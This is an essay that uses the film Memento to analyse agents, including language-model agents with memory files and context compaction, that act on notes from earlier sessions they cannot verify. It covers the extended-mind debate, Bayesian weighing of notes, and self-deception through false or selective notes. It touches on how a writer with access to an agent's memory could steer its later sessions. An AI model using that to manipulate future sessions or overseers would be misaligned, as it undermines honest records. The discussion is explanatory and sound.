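# Agents That Rely on Notes They Cannot Verify: The Memento Problem

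## Leonard Shelby's notes and the agents that resemble him

An agent faces the Memento problem when it must act on records from an earlier self but cannot check what that self knew or wanted. The name comes from Christopher Nolan's 2000 film *Memento*, in which a man who cannot form new memories hunts his wife's killer using photographs, tattoos and written reminders. Philosophers and psychologists have used the film to discuss memory, self-deception and responsibility. Software agents that run on language models now work in a similar way, starting each session with no memory of the last one and picking up the task from files.

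A note is any record that an agent keeps outside its own memory for later use, such as a tattoo, a captioned photograph or a memory file. The writer is the earlier self or session that makes the note. The reader is the later self or session that acts on it with no memory of writing it. People who keep ordinary diaries can usually recall why they wrote an entry, but Leonard Shelby, the film's protagonist, has only the note itself.

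### What Leonard keeps and what he loses

Leonard investigated insurance claims until two men broke into his home. One of them struck him on the head, and Leonard believes that this man, whom he knows only as John G., also raped and murdered his wife. Since the attack, which he calls "the Incident", he has had anterograde amnesia, an inability to form lasting new memories. Leonard denies having amnesia and says the problem is his short-term memory. But the cognitive psychologist Fernandez-Duque (2017) explains in *Memento's lessons* that most amnesia is of Leonard's kind, and that his long-term memory has failed, which covers events from two minutes ago as well as from childhood.

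The philosopher Robert Hopkins, in *‘Remember Leonard Shelby.’ Memento and the double life of memory*, sorts Leonard's remaining memory by type. Leonard still has his semantic memory, or memory for facts, of everything he learned before the attack, so he knows his name and his old job. He also has his episodic memory, or memory of particular events in his life, up to and including the attack. His habit memory, which lets him do things without thinking, can still form new habits. He still knows how to drive, and since the injury he has learned to search his pockets for photographs whenever he wants to know if he has met someone before.

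Beyond that, Leonard remembers only the last few minutes. In a chapter on *Memento*, the philosopher Kania (2009) puts the span at about fifteen minutes, though a few seconds of distraction can end it sooner. Natalie, a bartender, exploits this. She hides the pens in her house and goads Leonard into hitting her. After waiting outside for a few minutes, she comes back in and tells him that a man named Dodd gave her the bruises, and he believes her. Leonard's feelings can outlast his memory of what caused them. Kania points out that he stays tired after exertion and can be angry or guilty without knowing why.

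Even Leonard's memories from before the attack may be unreliable. He explains his condition to strangers by telling them about Sammy Jankis, an insurance claimant with the same condition, whose diabetic wife tested him by asking for one insulin injection after another until she fell into a fatal coma. Teddy, a policeman who has been helping Leonard and using him, says that the story is really about Leonard and his own wife. Kania thinks the film leaves this open. If Teddy is right, Leonard should remember that his wife had diabetes, since she had it before the attack, but he doesn't. A viewer who believes Teddy has to suppose that Leonard represses old memories as well as failing to form new ones.

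According to TCM's *Memento*, the film's press kit disclaimed accuracy in portraying Leonard's amnesia and said that Nolan wanted the condition for its metaphorical value. The clinician Baxendale (2004), in *Memories aren't made of this*, found that most amnesia in films bears little relation to reality, but treated Leonard as an exception because he keeps his identity, loses little of his past and struggles with everyday life. Nolan also gives the audience a version of the condition by presenting most of the film as scenes in reverse order, so each one opens before the viewer has seen what led to it.

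### The parts of his system

Leonard calls his way of coping a system, and he uses photographs in it to recognize people and things. He carries Polaroids of his car, his motel and the people he deals with, and he captions them so that he will know how to treat each one. On Natalie's he has written that she too has lost someone and will help him out of pity. Teddy's picture at first carries only the warning "Don't believe his lies"; later Leonard adds "He is the one" and "Kill him". When he reads the picture in the film's opening scene, the three lines look like a single verdict, and he shoots Teddy. One caption can also lead him to reject another. At Teddy's urging Leonard writes on Natalie's picture that he should not trust her, then finds the warning on Teddy's picture and scratches the new line out.

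Leonard cannot scratch out a tattoo. According to Fernandez-Duque, he tattoos information that is important and stable and uses photographs for the rest. His chest bears the statement, legible in a mirror, that John G. raped and murdered his wife. Other tattoos are numbered "facts" about the killer, such as "Fact 5: Drug dealer". Some concern method, and the study guide Shmoop lists "Notes can be lost" and "Camera doesn't lie" among them.

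A wall chart, which he unfolds in every new motel room, shows how the photographs relate to one another. He also uses it as a landmark. When he wakes in Dodd's room and sees no chart, he works out that the room is not his. The police file on his wife's death is the nearest thing he has to evidence that he did not make himself, but pages are missing, and he wonders why. He forgets its contents between readings, so he has to write down his conclusions or start again from the first page. His summaries mostly keep the conclusions without the reasons, whereas people with working memories, Hopkins observes, can remember both what they think about a matter and why they think it.

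Leonard relies on habit to use his notes, because he does not remember having them and needs a trained reflex to look for them. He is proud of this system, and over lunch he tells Teddy that eyewitnesses are unreliable and that the police catch killers with facts and notes, not recollections. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that the notebook of a forgetful man called Otto was literally part of his mind. Whether the same is true of Leonard's system depends largely on how reliable it is. The system fails, since Leonard kills at least two men who did not attack his wife. He contributes to the failure by knowingly recording Teddy's licence number as the killer's.

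### How a language-model agent stores and reloads information

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Its general knowledge is stored in numerical parameters set during training. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* that these parameters cannot be updated rapidly. An agent is such a model running in a loop with tools, such as a search engine or a program that edits files. At each step, the model has only its parameters and its context, which is the text it is given before it produces its next output. A conversation appears continuous because the surrounding software sends the whole history back to the model with every new message.

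Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, puts the context limit in March 2026 at 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for most models and perhaps a million for the best. An academic paper takes up about 10,000 tokens, so a review of thirty papers overflows most models before they have written anything. When the context fills up, the software can cut off the oldest part, or it can compact the context by having another model summarise the text so far and replacing that text with the summary. In Waites's implementation, a second agent monitors the token count, pauses the first agent at a threshold, has its context summarised, puts the summary back and lets the work resume.

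Each round of compaction loses something. Waites describes a user who mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. The summaries keep the sport but drop the gambling problem, so when the user asks for betting tips, the chatbot no longer has the fact that should have stopped it from giving them. Pinning a passage preserves it word for word, but somebody has to see in advance that it will matter. *Agent memory*, the Agentic AI Foundation's overview of current systems, warns that a mistaken conclusion may also survive in a summary after the supporting material that would expose the mistake has gone.

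The agent may not even realise that a summary has replaced its earlier context. Waites set the threshold to zero, so that a single message triggered compaction and reduced 3,404 tokens to 541. When he asked the agent if it had experienced compaction, it said no. It described the summary accurately but took it for a briefing that the system had supplied at the start of the conversation, and it maintained this under questioning. Waites then added one line to the context giving the number of compactions so far, which was enough for the same model to answer correctly. This was one exchange with one model, so it does not show how often such mistakes occur.

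Files are the other way to carry information forward, and they can outlast a whole session. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets the model Claude create, read, edit, rename and delete files in a directory. A standing instruction tells Claude to look at that directory before doing anything else, and to assume that its context might vanish at any moment, along with anything it has not written down. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends an opening session devoted mostly to setting up a progress log, a checklist of features and a pointer to any start-up script. Later sessions begin by reading these and end by updating the log. Claude should mark a feature as complete only after testing it from end to end, because it will rely on the log in the next session.

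People write some of these files and models write others. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes both kinds for its programming agent, Claude Code. Users write instructions, and the model writes notes for itself based on the corrections and preferences it encounters. Claude Code loads both at the start of a session, and Anthropic says that the model treats them as context, not as enforced configuration. A rule that a project's maintainers approved can therefore reach the model in much the same form as a guess from an earlier session. AAIF worries that the guess will gain more authority than it should.

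Hu and colleagues give the whole process a compact formal description. Let Mₜ stand for the contents of memory at step t. A formation step selects, from what the agent has just seen and produced, the material that may be useful later; it does not store everything verbatim. An evolution step merges this material into the store, settles conflicts and throws out what seems of little use. A retrieval step picks a portion mₜ that bears on the present situation. The agent's action is then

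aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q)

where π is the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, oₜ is what it can observe now, including any earlier conversation still visible to it, and Q is the task. At the start of a new session there is no earlier conversation. If the task description has stayed the same, the previous session can affect aₜ only through the retrieved notes and through whatever it changed in the world. The selection happens under an obvious handicap: as Anthropic puts it, the model has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

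### Where the likeness holds and where it breaks

Leonard depends on the same two routes, his notes and the state of the world as he finds it. For example, he wears a dead man's clothes, and a coaster he finds in them leads him to the bar where Natalie works. An agent has a standing instruction to read its memory directory, much as Leonard has trained himself to search his pockets. Neither Leonard nor the agent has any sense of elapsed time. Leonard asks how he can heal if he cannot feel time, and a model cannot tell whether two seconds or two hours have passed between messages unless the software supplies a clock.

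Both also treat old records as authority for new actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) contrasts agents that reset after each task with agents whose stored state affects what they do later. If an agent resets, its designer can assess safety one task at a time by checking that the prompt is clean and that the agent has permission to use its tools. Those checks are not enough when an old record can prompt or authorize a new action, because the record's origin and scope date from an earlier occasion and few systems re-examine them. In a corpus of 435 works, Ding and colleagues found more attention to accumulating and retrieving stored state than to governing or repairing it.

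The most important difference is that an agent may have logs. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps an append-only record of everything that happened in a session, outside the model's context. A later process can go back and read the events that led up to a given moment. Leonard could do this only if someone had been filming him. But not every agent has such a record, and when a summary replaces messages that the software has not stored, those messages are lost.

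An agent can also run as many copies. A service scales up by starting many stateless instances of the loop that calls the model, so a hundred instances may read the same note at once, and the instance that wrote it may still be running. Leonard is one man, and he reads his notes one at a time. His anger and fatigue also persist through his memory loss, whereas a fresh session has only what the software gives it.

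Leonard also remembers his life before the injury, including his wife, his home and his reason for revenge, and he would keep these memories even if he lost every photograph. A language model has general knowledge and settled dispositions from training (Claude, for example, will usually refuse to write sensitive information into its memory files), but it has no memory of taking on its current task and learns of it from its context. An agent's notes may therefore be its only source for what it is supposed to do and how much it has done.

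### Steering, misreading and the effect on goals

*Memento* combines three questions that need separate answers. One is about deliberate manipulation. A writer who knows that the reader will not remember can invent, omit or destroy notes to make the reader believe or do something, and the reader may have no way to notice.

A note can also be misread without anyone intending it. On a photograph of Dodd, Leonard writes "Get rid of him" and adds that he should ask Natalie. He presumably knows what he means when he writes this, but by the time he finds Dodd bound in a closet, he has only the words. They could mean killing Dodd or driving him out of town, and Leonard chooses to drive him out.

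Even if every note were honest and every reader careful, it would be unclear whether relying on notes makes goals more stable or less. Hopkins argues that Leonard cannot move past the Incident because no later event can weaken its hold on him. If Teddy is telling the truth, Leonard killed the real John G. long ago and went on hunting. This suggests that living by notes makes a goal almost impossible to change. Yet one new tattoo is enough to make him hunt a different man. Similarly, an agent that learns its task from a file may keep the same goal through hundreds of sessions, or one edit to the file may replace it at once.

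## What a reader can and cannot establish from a note

A reader may be unable to verify that a note is true, that he wrote it, that he wrote it sincerely, or that it still applies. A note is unverifiable when the reader cannot establish its truth, origin or intended meaning at the moment of acting on it. When Leonard reads "Don't believe his lies" on Teddy's photograph, he can tell from the handwriting that he wrote the warning, but not whether it is true, sincere or still applicable.

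The other three can fail separately. An honest writer may mishear an address or trust the wrong informant. Leonard recorded Teddy's licence number as the killer's in his own handwriting, but he did not believe it. A sincere and accurate note can also go out of date. A note that a museum is closed for repairs may mislead someone who reads it a year later.

The warning about Natalie is harder to classify. Leonard writes it himself and presumably believes it at the time, but the judgement is Teddy's. Fernandez-Duque points out that Leonard would later be unable to remember that it came from an untrustworthy source. Source memory, the ability to remember where information came from, is fragile in everyone. People often recall a fact but forget who told them, or whether they saw it or imagined it. Leonard has this trouble with every record he makes. A language-model agent may have even less to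 go by unless a signature or log identifies the writer, because typed text, unlike handwriting, looks the same whoever entered it.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers describe Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his reasoning and behaviour as Inga's stored memory guides hers.

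The most common reply is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the museum's location when he looked it up. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark answers that Inga could be described the same way, as believing her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Nobody describes her that way, because she uses her memory without having beliefs about it. Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it just as directly, so Clark thinks a belief about the notebook adds nothing to the explanation of what he does.

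Clark and Chalmers give four features that make Otto a clear case of belief. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, and he automatically endorses what he finds. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is there. They are unsure whether belief requires this last feature, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Clark left it out of his later list, where he explained that automatic endorsement means the user should trust the information about as much as a clear memory and should not usually subject it to critical scrutiny. In comments on Aizawa's online post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, Chalmers explained that to endorse something here means, more or less, to believe it consciously at that moment. He added that he and Clark had not offered the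 features as strict conditions for belief.

An entry can meet these conditions and still be false. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who mistakenly wrote that the museum is on 51st Street, and they say he believes it is there. The first three conditions describe how a reader uses a notebook now, so a notebook full of errors could satisfy them. The fourth, past endorsement, concerns the entry's history, and a reader who cannot remember writing the entry has no direct way to tell whether he ever endorsed it.

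Clark begins his paper with a character telling Leonard that he doesn't know anything, because he will have forgotten their conversation in ten minutes. Leonard thinks that he learns new things every day, thanks to his photographs and tattoos. Clark accepts that if the notes meet the requirements, they could count as additions to Leonard's long-term knowledge and standing beliefs. By the end he is less committed, and leaves open whether Leonard really gains beliefs with every new tattoo. Smart, in *Extended Memory, the Extended Mind, and the Nature of Technology-Mediated Memory Enhancement*, is more willing to treat Leonard as an example of extended memory, and suggests that some of the machinery of his memory now lies outside his brain.

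Leonard's tattoos seem to fit Clark's description better than his captions do. Leonard treats the tattoos as settled facts but checks the captions against one another, whereas Otto does not scrutinize his notebook in this way. Even if every tattoo is a belief, a false one cannot be knowledge. Automatic endorsement helps a note count as a belief, but it also makes a false note dangerous, because the reader acts on it without checking.

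### Tampering and self-monitoring

Clark reports an objection from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who points out that diaries and similar tools sit in a shared space where other people can interfere with them. Sterelny argues that information inside the body needs less and less checking because it passes between parts that have evolved to cooperate. But perception has to deal with animals that hide and people who deceive, so a cat crossing a lawn may stop to check even a path that seems clear. Because Otto uses perception to read his notebook, Sterelny concludes that the notebook is a tool and not part of Otto's mind.

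Clark agrees that notebooks are vulnerable but denies that people always guard against the danger. Viewers of a short film clip often miss large changes to a scene while attending to something else, and stage magicians rely on the same weakness. Clark explains that because such trickery is rare, we normally treat the visible world as a stable store of information we can consult again. Otto treats his notebook the same way. Clark says that if Otto noticed someone tampering with the notebook and became cautious, it would stop being part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers add that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and that this mere possibility does not mean she lacks beliefs.

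Clark also suggests that if Otto doesn't worry about people forging entries, his notebook may be as secure as it needs to be. This is reasonable for someone who would notice repeated trouble and grow more careful. Leonard forgets each deception unless he writes it down, so he might trust his notes just as much after people had abused them many times. His trust may help make the notes count as his beliefs, but it is poor evidence that the notes are secure.

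Another objection is that remembering includes a kind of check that reading lacks. Fernandez-Duque says that remembering an episode also brings back its context, imagery and emotions. Natalie asks Leonard for these when she tells him to close his eyes and remember his wife instead of reciting a description. If these details are missing or don't fit, the person has some reason to doubt the memory. People can also distrust what they remember. Aizawa imagines Dotto, who refuses to rely on the names that come to mind when he sees faces, although they are always right. Aizawa takes this to show that trust has nothing to do with whether something is a memory. In the same discussion, Daniel Weiskopf suggested that Dotto remembers the names but doesn't believe them. A careful reader could treat a note the same way, keeping the information without yet accepting it.

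Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, thinks the comparison goes wrong earlier, because Clark and Chalmers picture even Inga's memory as something like a notebook. He suggests that remembering might be better understood as a type of action than as retrieval from a store. Clark accepts that recall is active and is affected by a person's mood, goals and later experiences. He claims only that information retrieved from a notebook guides behaviour in the same way as information retrieved from memory.

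Recall is an active process, which also makes it prone to errors that notes avoid. An experimenter can make a witness misremember the colour of a car in an accident, but cannot change the colour in a note the witness wrote at the time. Fernandez-Duque reports that confidence in a memory correlates only weakly with its accuracy. So Leonard is partly right to prefer notes to recollections, because a note does not change the way a memory does. But the note may have been wrong when he wrote it, and he no longer has the surrounding details that might have made him suspicious.

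### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

People with normal memories also forget why they believe things. In *Memory, Belief and Time*, Weatherson (2015) says he remembers that the Chicago White Sox won baseball's World Series in 2005, though he remembers neither the event nor how he learned of it. He argues that the fact became part of his evidence in 2005 and has remained so since. Tyler Burge defends the related view that memory can preserve a belief's justification along with the belief. If notes worked like this, Leonard's well-founded conclusions would stay justified after he had forgotten the reasons for them.

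Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, argues that a diary gives its writer testimony from a former self, and that the writer needs reasons in the present for thinking this person was sincere and reliable. He describes a detective who concludes from his clues that Professor Plum committed a murder, and later reports this to the chief of police without recalling the clues. The detective's justification still depends on how good the clues were, but the chief has never seen them, so he needs his own reasons for trusting the detective. Years later, the detective has forgotten the whole matter and finds his conclusion in an old diary. Barnett thinks the detective is now in the same position as the chief.

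To defend this, Barnett imagines a diary with two entries. The writer had good reasons for one conclusion and bad reasons for the other, but the reader sees only the conclusions and has nothing to favour either. Barnett concludes that the reader is equally justified, or equally unjustified, in believing both. If the original reasons still determined what the reader is justified in believing, he would be justified in accepting the first entry and rejecting the second, which Barnett finds plainly irrational. It makes no difference that the reader wrote the entries himself, and Barnett would say the same about statements from two strangers who seemed equally credible.

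Barnett distinguishes memory from a diary by the reasons for which a person holds a belief. Memory usually preserves a belief together with its reasons. Someone who reads a forgotten diary entry forms a new belief because of what is written there. Barnett therefore allows that Otto's notebook may be an exception. If Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto believed the address all along, the notebook may also preserve his reasons for believing it, such as the name of a trusted source written beside it.

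Oddly, Leonard's beliefs can be less justified if his notes count as memory than if they count as testimony. Suppose one of his tattoos records a conclusion he reached for bad reasons. If the tattoo is part of his mind and preserves those reasons, his belief is unjustified, even though he cannot see what is wrong with it. If the tattoo is only testimony, he may be justified in believing it, provided he now has good reasons to trust his earlier self.

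Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can still justify a belief after a person has truly forgotten it. Barnett's defence of memory concentrates on people who still have their reasons stored, and he leaves the harder cases open. He lists Gilbert Harman among those who deny that forgotten evidence can justify a belief. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022) recounts Harman's other view that people should not clutter their minds with trivialities. The two views are compatible, since it may be sensible to forget evidence even if it then stops supporting the belief. The dispute matters less for notes than for memory. Weatherson and Barnett both think that memory can carry evidence or justification forward, but deny that testimony can.

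### How far a note should move its reader

If a note is testimony, the reader should compare how likely he would be to find it if its claim were true with how likely he would be to find it if the claim were false. Let C be the claim and N the fact that the note exists. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(C | N) = P(N | C) P(C) / [P(N | C) P(C) + P(N | not C) P(not C)]

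Here P(C) is the prior, the probability the reader gave the claim before finding the note. Suppose Leonard thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a man deals drugs, and then finds a note in his own writing that the man is a dealer. If he would write such a note 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, his new probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. If he would write it 45% of the time when it was false, the result is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.315), or about 0.46. He records true claims just as often in both cases, but in the second he should still think the man is probably not a dealer.

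After reading the note, Leonard should multiply his odds by the ratio of the two rates, called the likelihood ratio. His starting odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7 if the ratio is 9, but only 6 to 7 if it is 2.

The false rate includes every way the note could exist without its claim being true. The writer may have been mistaken or lying, or someone else may have forged the note. If the claim is about the present, the note may also have been true when written but since gone out of date. Recognising the handwriting rules out only forgery, so it may help little. Suppose forgeries account for 2 of the 45 percentage points and Leonard can always recognise his own hand. Ruling out forgery then cuts the false rate to 43% and raises his probability that the claim is true from 0.46 to 0.47.

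If a note is equally likely to exist whether its claim is true or false (a likelihood ratio of 1), it should not change the reader's confidence in that claim. Weatherson discusses a similar puzzle by Frank Arntzenius. Guardians flip a fair coin to decide whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If he comes by sea, they replace his memory of the journey with a memory of the mountains. Either way he arrives remembering mountains, and he knows about the arrangement in advance. Many philosophers think he should then be only 50% confident that he came by the mountains, even if he did. Weatherson resists the usual explanation, which assumes that the traveller's only evidence is how things now seem to him.

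That dispute is about memory, and a case with a photograph is simpler. Suppose the traveller forgets the journey completely, and the guardians put a picture of the mountain path in his pocket whichever way he came. Since he would find the picture either way, his confidence that he took that path should stay at one half, even if the picture is genuine and he did take it.

Leonard also has to estimate the rates. If he thinks false rates of 10% and 45% are equally likely, he should use their average, 27.5%, which gives a probability of about 0.58. The calculation treats the rates as fixed, so it does not cover a writer who chooses what to record based on how the reader is likely to react.

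### Copies and circular checks

Finding the same claim in two places can be strong evidence. If Leonard wrote two notes on separate occasions, from separate evidence, and each has a likelihood ratio of 9, the odds that the claim is true rise from 3 to 7 up to 243 to 7, a probability of about 0.97.

If he copied the second note from the first, it stays at 0.79. To see why, call the notes N₁ and N₂. Once the reader has taken N₁ into account, the further effect of N₂ depends on

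P(N₂ | N₁, C) / P(N₂ | N₁, not C)

Someone who copies whatever he finds is just as likely to copy a false claim as a true one, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. Leonard could easily be misled in this way if he copied a mistake from his summary of the police file onto the wall chart and later had it tattooed on his arm. A language-model agent can write a guess in a progress log and repeat it in a summary, so that in its next session it finds the guess twice and takes the repetition for confirmation.

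A copy of a note can be useful if the writer checked the claim again before copying it. Comparing the copy with the original may also show that someone has since altered the original. But to tell whether two notes are independent, the reader needs to know who wrote them, when, on what evidence and for what purpose, and he often cannot find this out.

A reader who checks a note against others by the same writer is still relying on that writer. Leonard rejects the warning about Natalie because he trusts the warning about Teddy, but he doesn't remember writing either one. If two notes contradict each other, the reader can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which one to keep.

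Agreement between notes may not show that the writer was careful. Suppose Leonard thinks his earlier self was equally likely to have been careful or careless. Either writer would record a claim 90% of the time if it were true, but if it were false, the careful writer would record it 10% of the time and the careless writer 45%. Leonard finds two notes, made on separate occasions, that identify the same man as a dealer. If the prior probability that the man is a dealer is 30%, a careful writer would leave such a pair 25% of the time and a careless writer about 38% of the time, because the careless writer records more false claims. The agreement therefore lowers the probability that the writer was careful from 50% to about 39%. Leonard should still become more confident that the man is a dealer, but only to about 77%, compared with 97% if he knew the writer was careful.

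To verify a note, a reader needs a check that doesn't depend on his notes. In Weatherson's version of the Shangri La story, a friend called Laurie watches the traveller's journey on a distant screen, through a camera hidden in his glasses. The guardians cannot alter her memory, so she can tell him which path he took. Sometimes the reader can check the facts directly. Leonard can drive to an address to see if the building is there, and an agent can rerun a program instead of trusting a note that it works. It is much harder to check a note about an event that left no other trace, or about what the writer was thinking.

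Perhaps a reader does not need to prove that his notes are reliable before using them. Some philosophers hold that a person's word is enough reason to believe something if there is no evidence against the claim or the speaker. Weatherson calls these direct theories of testimony, and Barnett also leaves room for some trust by default. This would let the reader avoid circular reasoning, but his protection against false notes comes from the condition that he has no contrary evidence, and Leonard can meet that condition by forgetting. A few minutes after Teddy says that the real John G. is already dead, Leonard no longer remembers hearing it and knows of no reason to doubt his tattoos.

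## Writing false or selective notes to steer a later self

A reader who cannot check his notes can be misled by anyone who can write in them, and nobody has easier access than his earlier self. Leonard manipulates himself most thoroughly in a scene that ends Memento but falls in the middle of its story, and it takes him only a few minutes.

### The licence number and the two photographs

Teddy sends Leonard to a derelict building, where Leonard mistakes Jimmy Grantz, a drug dealer, for John G. and strangles him. Teddy wants Jimmy dead so that he can take the $200,000 Jimmy has brought for a deal, and he has prepared Leonard by telephone. Kania's *Introduction* (2009) to a volume of essays on the film recounts that Leonard was tattooing "Fact 5: Access to drugs" on his thigh when Teddy suggested that the killer was a dealer, and Leonard changed the wording.

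As he drags Jimmy's body downstairs, Leonard thinks he hears the word "Sammy" and worries that he has attacked the wrong man. When Teddy arrives, Leonard pretends not to know him, and Teddy poses as a passing policeman until Leonard hits him. Shmoop points out that Leonard is for once using his condition to manipulate somebody else. Teddy then says that Leonard killed the real John G. some time ago and that he has been using Leonard ever since.

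Leonard throws Teddy's car keys into long grass to gain time. He writes "Don't believe his lies" on Teddy's Polaroid and burns two others, one of Jimmy's body and one Teddy took of Leonard covered in blood, smiling and pointing to an empty patch of skin on his chest. If Teddy is telling the truth, the second photo records Leonard's joy at the death of the real John G. Leonard then copies down Teddy's licence number as "Fact 6", for his next tattoo, photographs Jimmy's Jaguar and drives it to a tattoo parlour. He does this deliberately, reasoning that Teddy is also a John G. and can be his John G. He asks himself whether he lies to himself to be happy, and decides that in Teddy's case he will.

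Leonard's plan works over the next two days, although he no longer remembers making it. Teddy finds him at the tattoo parlour and urges him to leave town, but Leonard reads the warning on the photograph and escapes through a back window. Natalie traces the licence number and gives him a copy of Teddy's driving licence, which is in the name of John Edward Gammell. Leonard reviews this evidence in his motel room, concludes that Teddy is the killer, and telephones him. He later drives with Teddy to the derelict building and shoots him.

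Natalie's search was a real check against an official record, but it made matters worse. The plate number was Teddy's, and his name fitted. But the search could not show that the number was connected to the murder, and Leonard's only evidence for that was his tattoo.

### Four ways to mislead a reader

Hopkins says Leonard commits two crimes against his own system in this scene. He records information he knows is false, and he erases the best evidence that his project has gone wrong. Leonard also misleads his later self less conspicuously, by leaving things out and by writing things that are true.

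The reader of a fabricated note can at least test it. If Leonard had learned that Teddy was in another city on the night of the attack, he would have had a reason to doubt Fact 6. Destroying a record removes that chance, though it may leave a visible gap, like the missing pages in the police file. An omission may leave no visible gap at all. Leonard writes down nothing of what Teddy has told him, and because his notes were never complete, he cannot tell later that anything is missing. The same is true of the bare patch on his chest, where the film briefly shows his wife touching a tattoo that reads "I've done it" as he drives to the tattoo parlour. Without that tattoo, Leonard will assume that he has not yet had his revenge, but his chest would look the same if he had taken revenge and never recorded it.

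The warning on Teddy's photograph is partly fair, because Teddy has lied to Leonard repeatedly. But Leonard writes it just after Teddy tells him something that may be true, so that he will not believe it if he hears it again. The picture of the Jaguar is also accurate, but when Leonard later finds it in his pocket, he will think the car is his. Even the name "Teddy" on the Polaroid misleads. Teddy told Leonard to write it, saying he was undercover, so the name on his driving licence looks like one he had been hiding. Someone who checked these notes one by one would find little wrong with them. They mislead because of what the writer chose to record and what he left out, and only a reader who suspects this can discount them.

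### Fooling oneself on purpose

Leonard's plan is easy to follow, even though philosophers have struggled to explain how anyone could deceive himself on purpose. The traditional approach starts from lying to someone else, where the liar believes a statement is false and intentionally gets another person to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out two paradoxes that arise when the liar and the victim are the same person.

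The static paradox is about the self-deceiver's state of mind. As the liar he believes the statement is false, and as the victim he believes it is true, but it seems impossible to believe both at once in full awareness. The dynamic paradox is about the process of deceiving himself. He has to know his plan to carry it out, but if he knows it, he will not be fooled. A minority of philosophers have concluded that self-deception is impossible or even incoherent.

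The philosopher Gibson lists three common ways of escaping the dynamic paradox. One can deny that both of the conflicting beliefs are full beliefs, deny that the self is unified, or deny that self-deception is fully intentional. Leonard's case seems to need none of these concessions at any single moment. Let p be the claim that Teddy is the killer, t₁ the time of writing and t₂ the time of reading:

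at t₁, Leonard believes not-p and intends that he will later believe p;

at t₂, Leonard believes p and remembers nothing of t₁.

He never holds the two beliefs at the same time, so the static paradox does not arise. The dynamic paradox does not arise either, because he forgets the plan before it fools him. Philosophers call this temporal partitioning. It divides a person's life into stretches of time and does not require a hidden part of the mind that deceives the rest.

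A person without amnesia can also use false notes to deceive a later self. In the encyclopedia's example, an official who has been involved in something illegal destroys the records of it and creates false ones, such as diary entries and emails. She expects to forget over the next few months that she did this. When investigators come a year later, she has forgotten the tampering, reads her own false evidence and sincerely believes that she was not involved. Her plan is much riskier than Leonard's, because he can count on forgetting within minutes, while she would still remember everything after a week and cannot be sure that a year will be enough.

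The plan can sometimes succeed even if the person remembers it. The encyclopedia also describes an atheist who sets out to believe in God because it seems the best bet. Once she believes, she may recall her motive and think that God's grace led her to the truth by an unworthy path. Leonard, however, trusts a tattoo because he assumes he was honest when he had it made, so he would have no reason to believe Fact 6 if he remembered inventing it.

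The official and the atheist both rely on a process that carries on without their attention. The term "autonomous means" for such processes comes from Johnston's *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind* (1988). They include the normal fading of memory and people's tendency to come to believe what they practise. The official has to intend the deception while she is forging her diary, but afterwards she only has to forget. If she had to keep guiding the deception, she would have to keep in mind what she was hiding. Leonard relies on his amnesia to make him forget the plan and on his habit of trusting tattoos to produce the belief.

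Leonard therefore cannot supervise the deception or call it off. Someone who lies to a friend can watch the friend's face, add a detail if the story sounds unconvincing, or confess the next morning. Before he forgets, Leonard has to predict everything his later self will do, and an hour later he would not know there was anything to regret. Some philosophers take the role of autonomous means as a hint that the deception itself is not really intentional. That seems too strong for Leonard, who wants this particular result and gets it. But he acts on his intention only at the start, and he is not intentionally deceiving himself at any later moment.

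### Whether it counts as self-deception

Critics of temporal partitioning, including the philosopher Neil Levy, object that cases like the official's lack the tension of ordinary self-deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this tension with Ellen, a student who insists that she is doing well in biology but behaves as if part of her knows she isn't. She never looks at her test results, hurries away when her teacher wants to talk, and feels a flash of dread at an email about her performance. Leonard shows no such tension about Fact 6. He is eager to have the number traced, and he avoids nothing because his amnesia has erased the memories he might have wanted to avoid.

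Leonard may be more like Ellen when it comes to his wife. While watching television at Natalie's house, he sees his tattoo about Sammy Jankis and briefly remembers flicking a needle. If Teddy is right about the insulin, Leonard keeps remembering traces of the truth and explaining them away. The film may therefore contain ordinary self-deception as well as the deliberate kind.

In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) argues that ordinary self-deception does not involve an intention to deceive, and that philosophers have made it mysterious by modelling it on lying. On his view, wishing that something were true can bias how a person treats the evidence, even if the person never believed the opposite. He cites an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine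 were less convinced of the connection than women who consumed little. The difference was much smaller among the men, whom the article did not threaten. When Kunda described a milder danger, the women who consumed a lot were as convinced as those who consumed little. Mele suggests that the threatened women either looked harder for faults in the article or read it less carefully, and neither would require a plan to deceive themselves.

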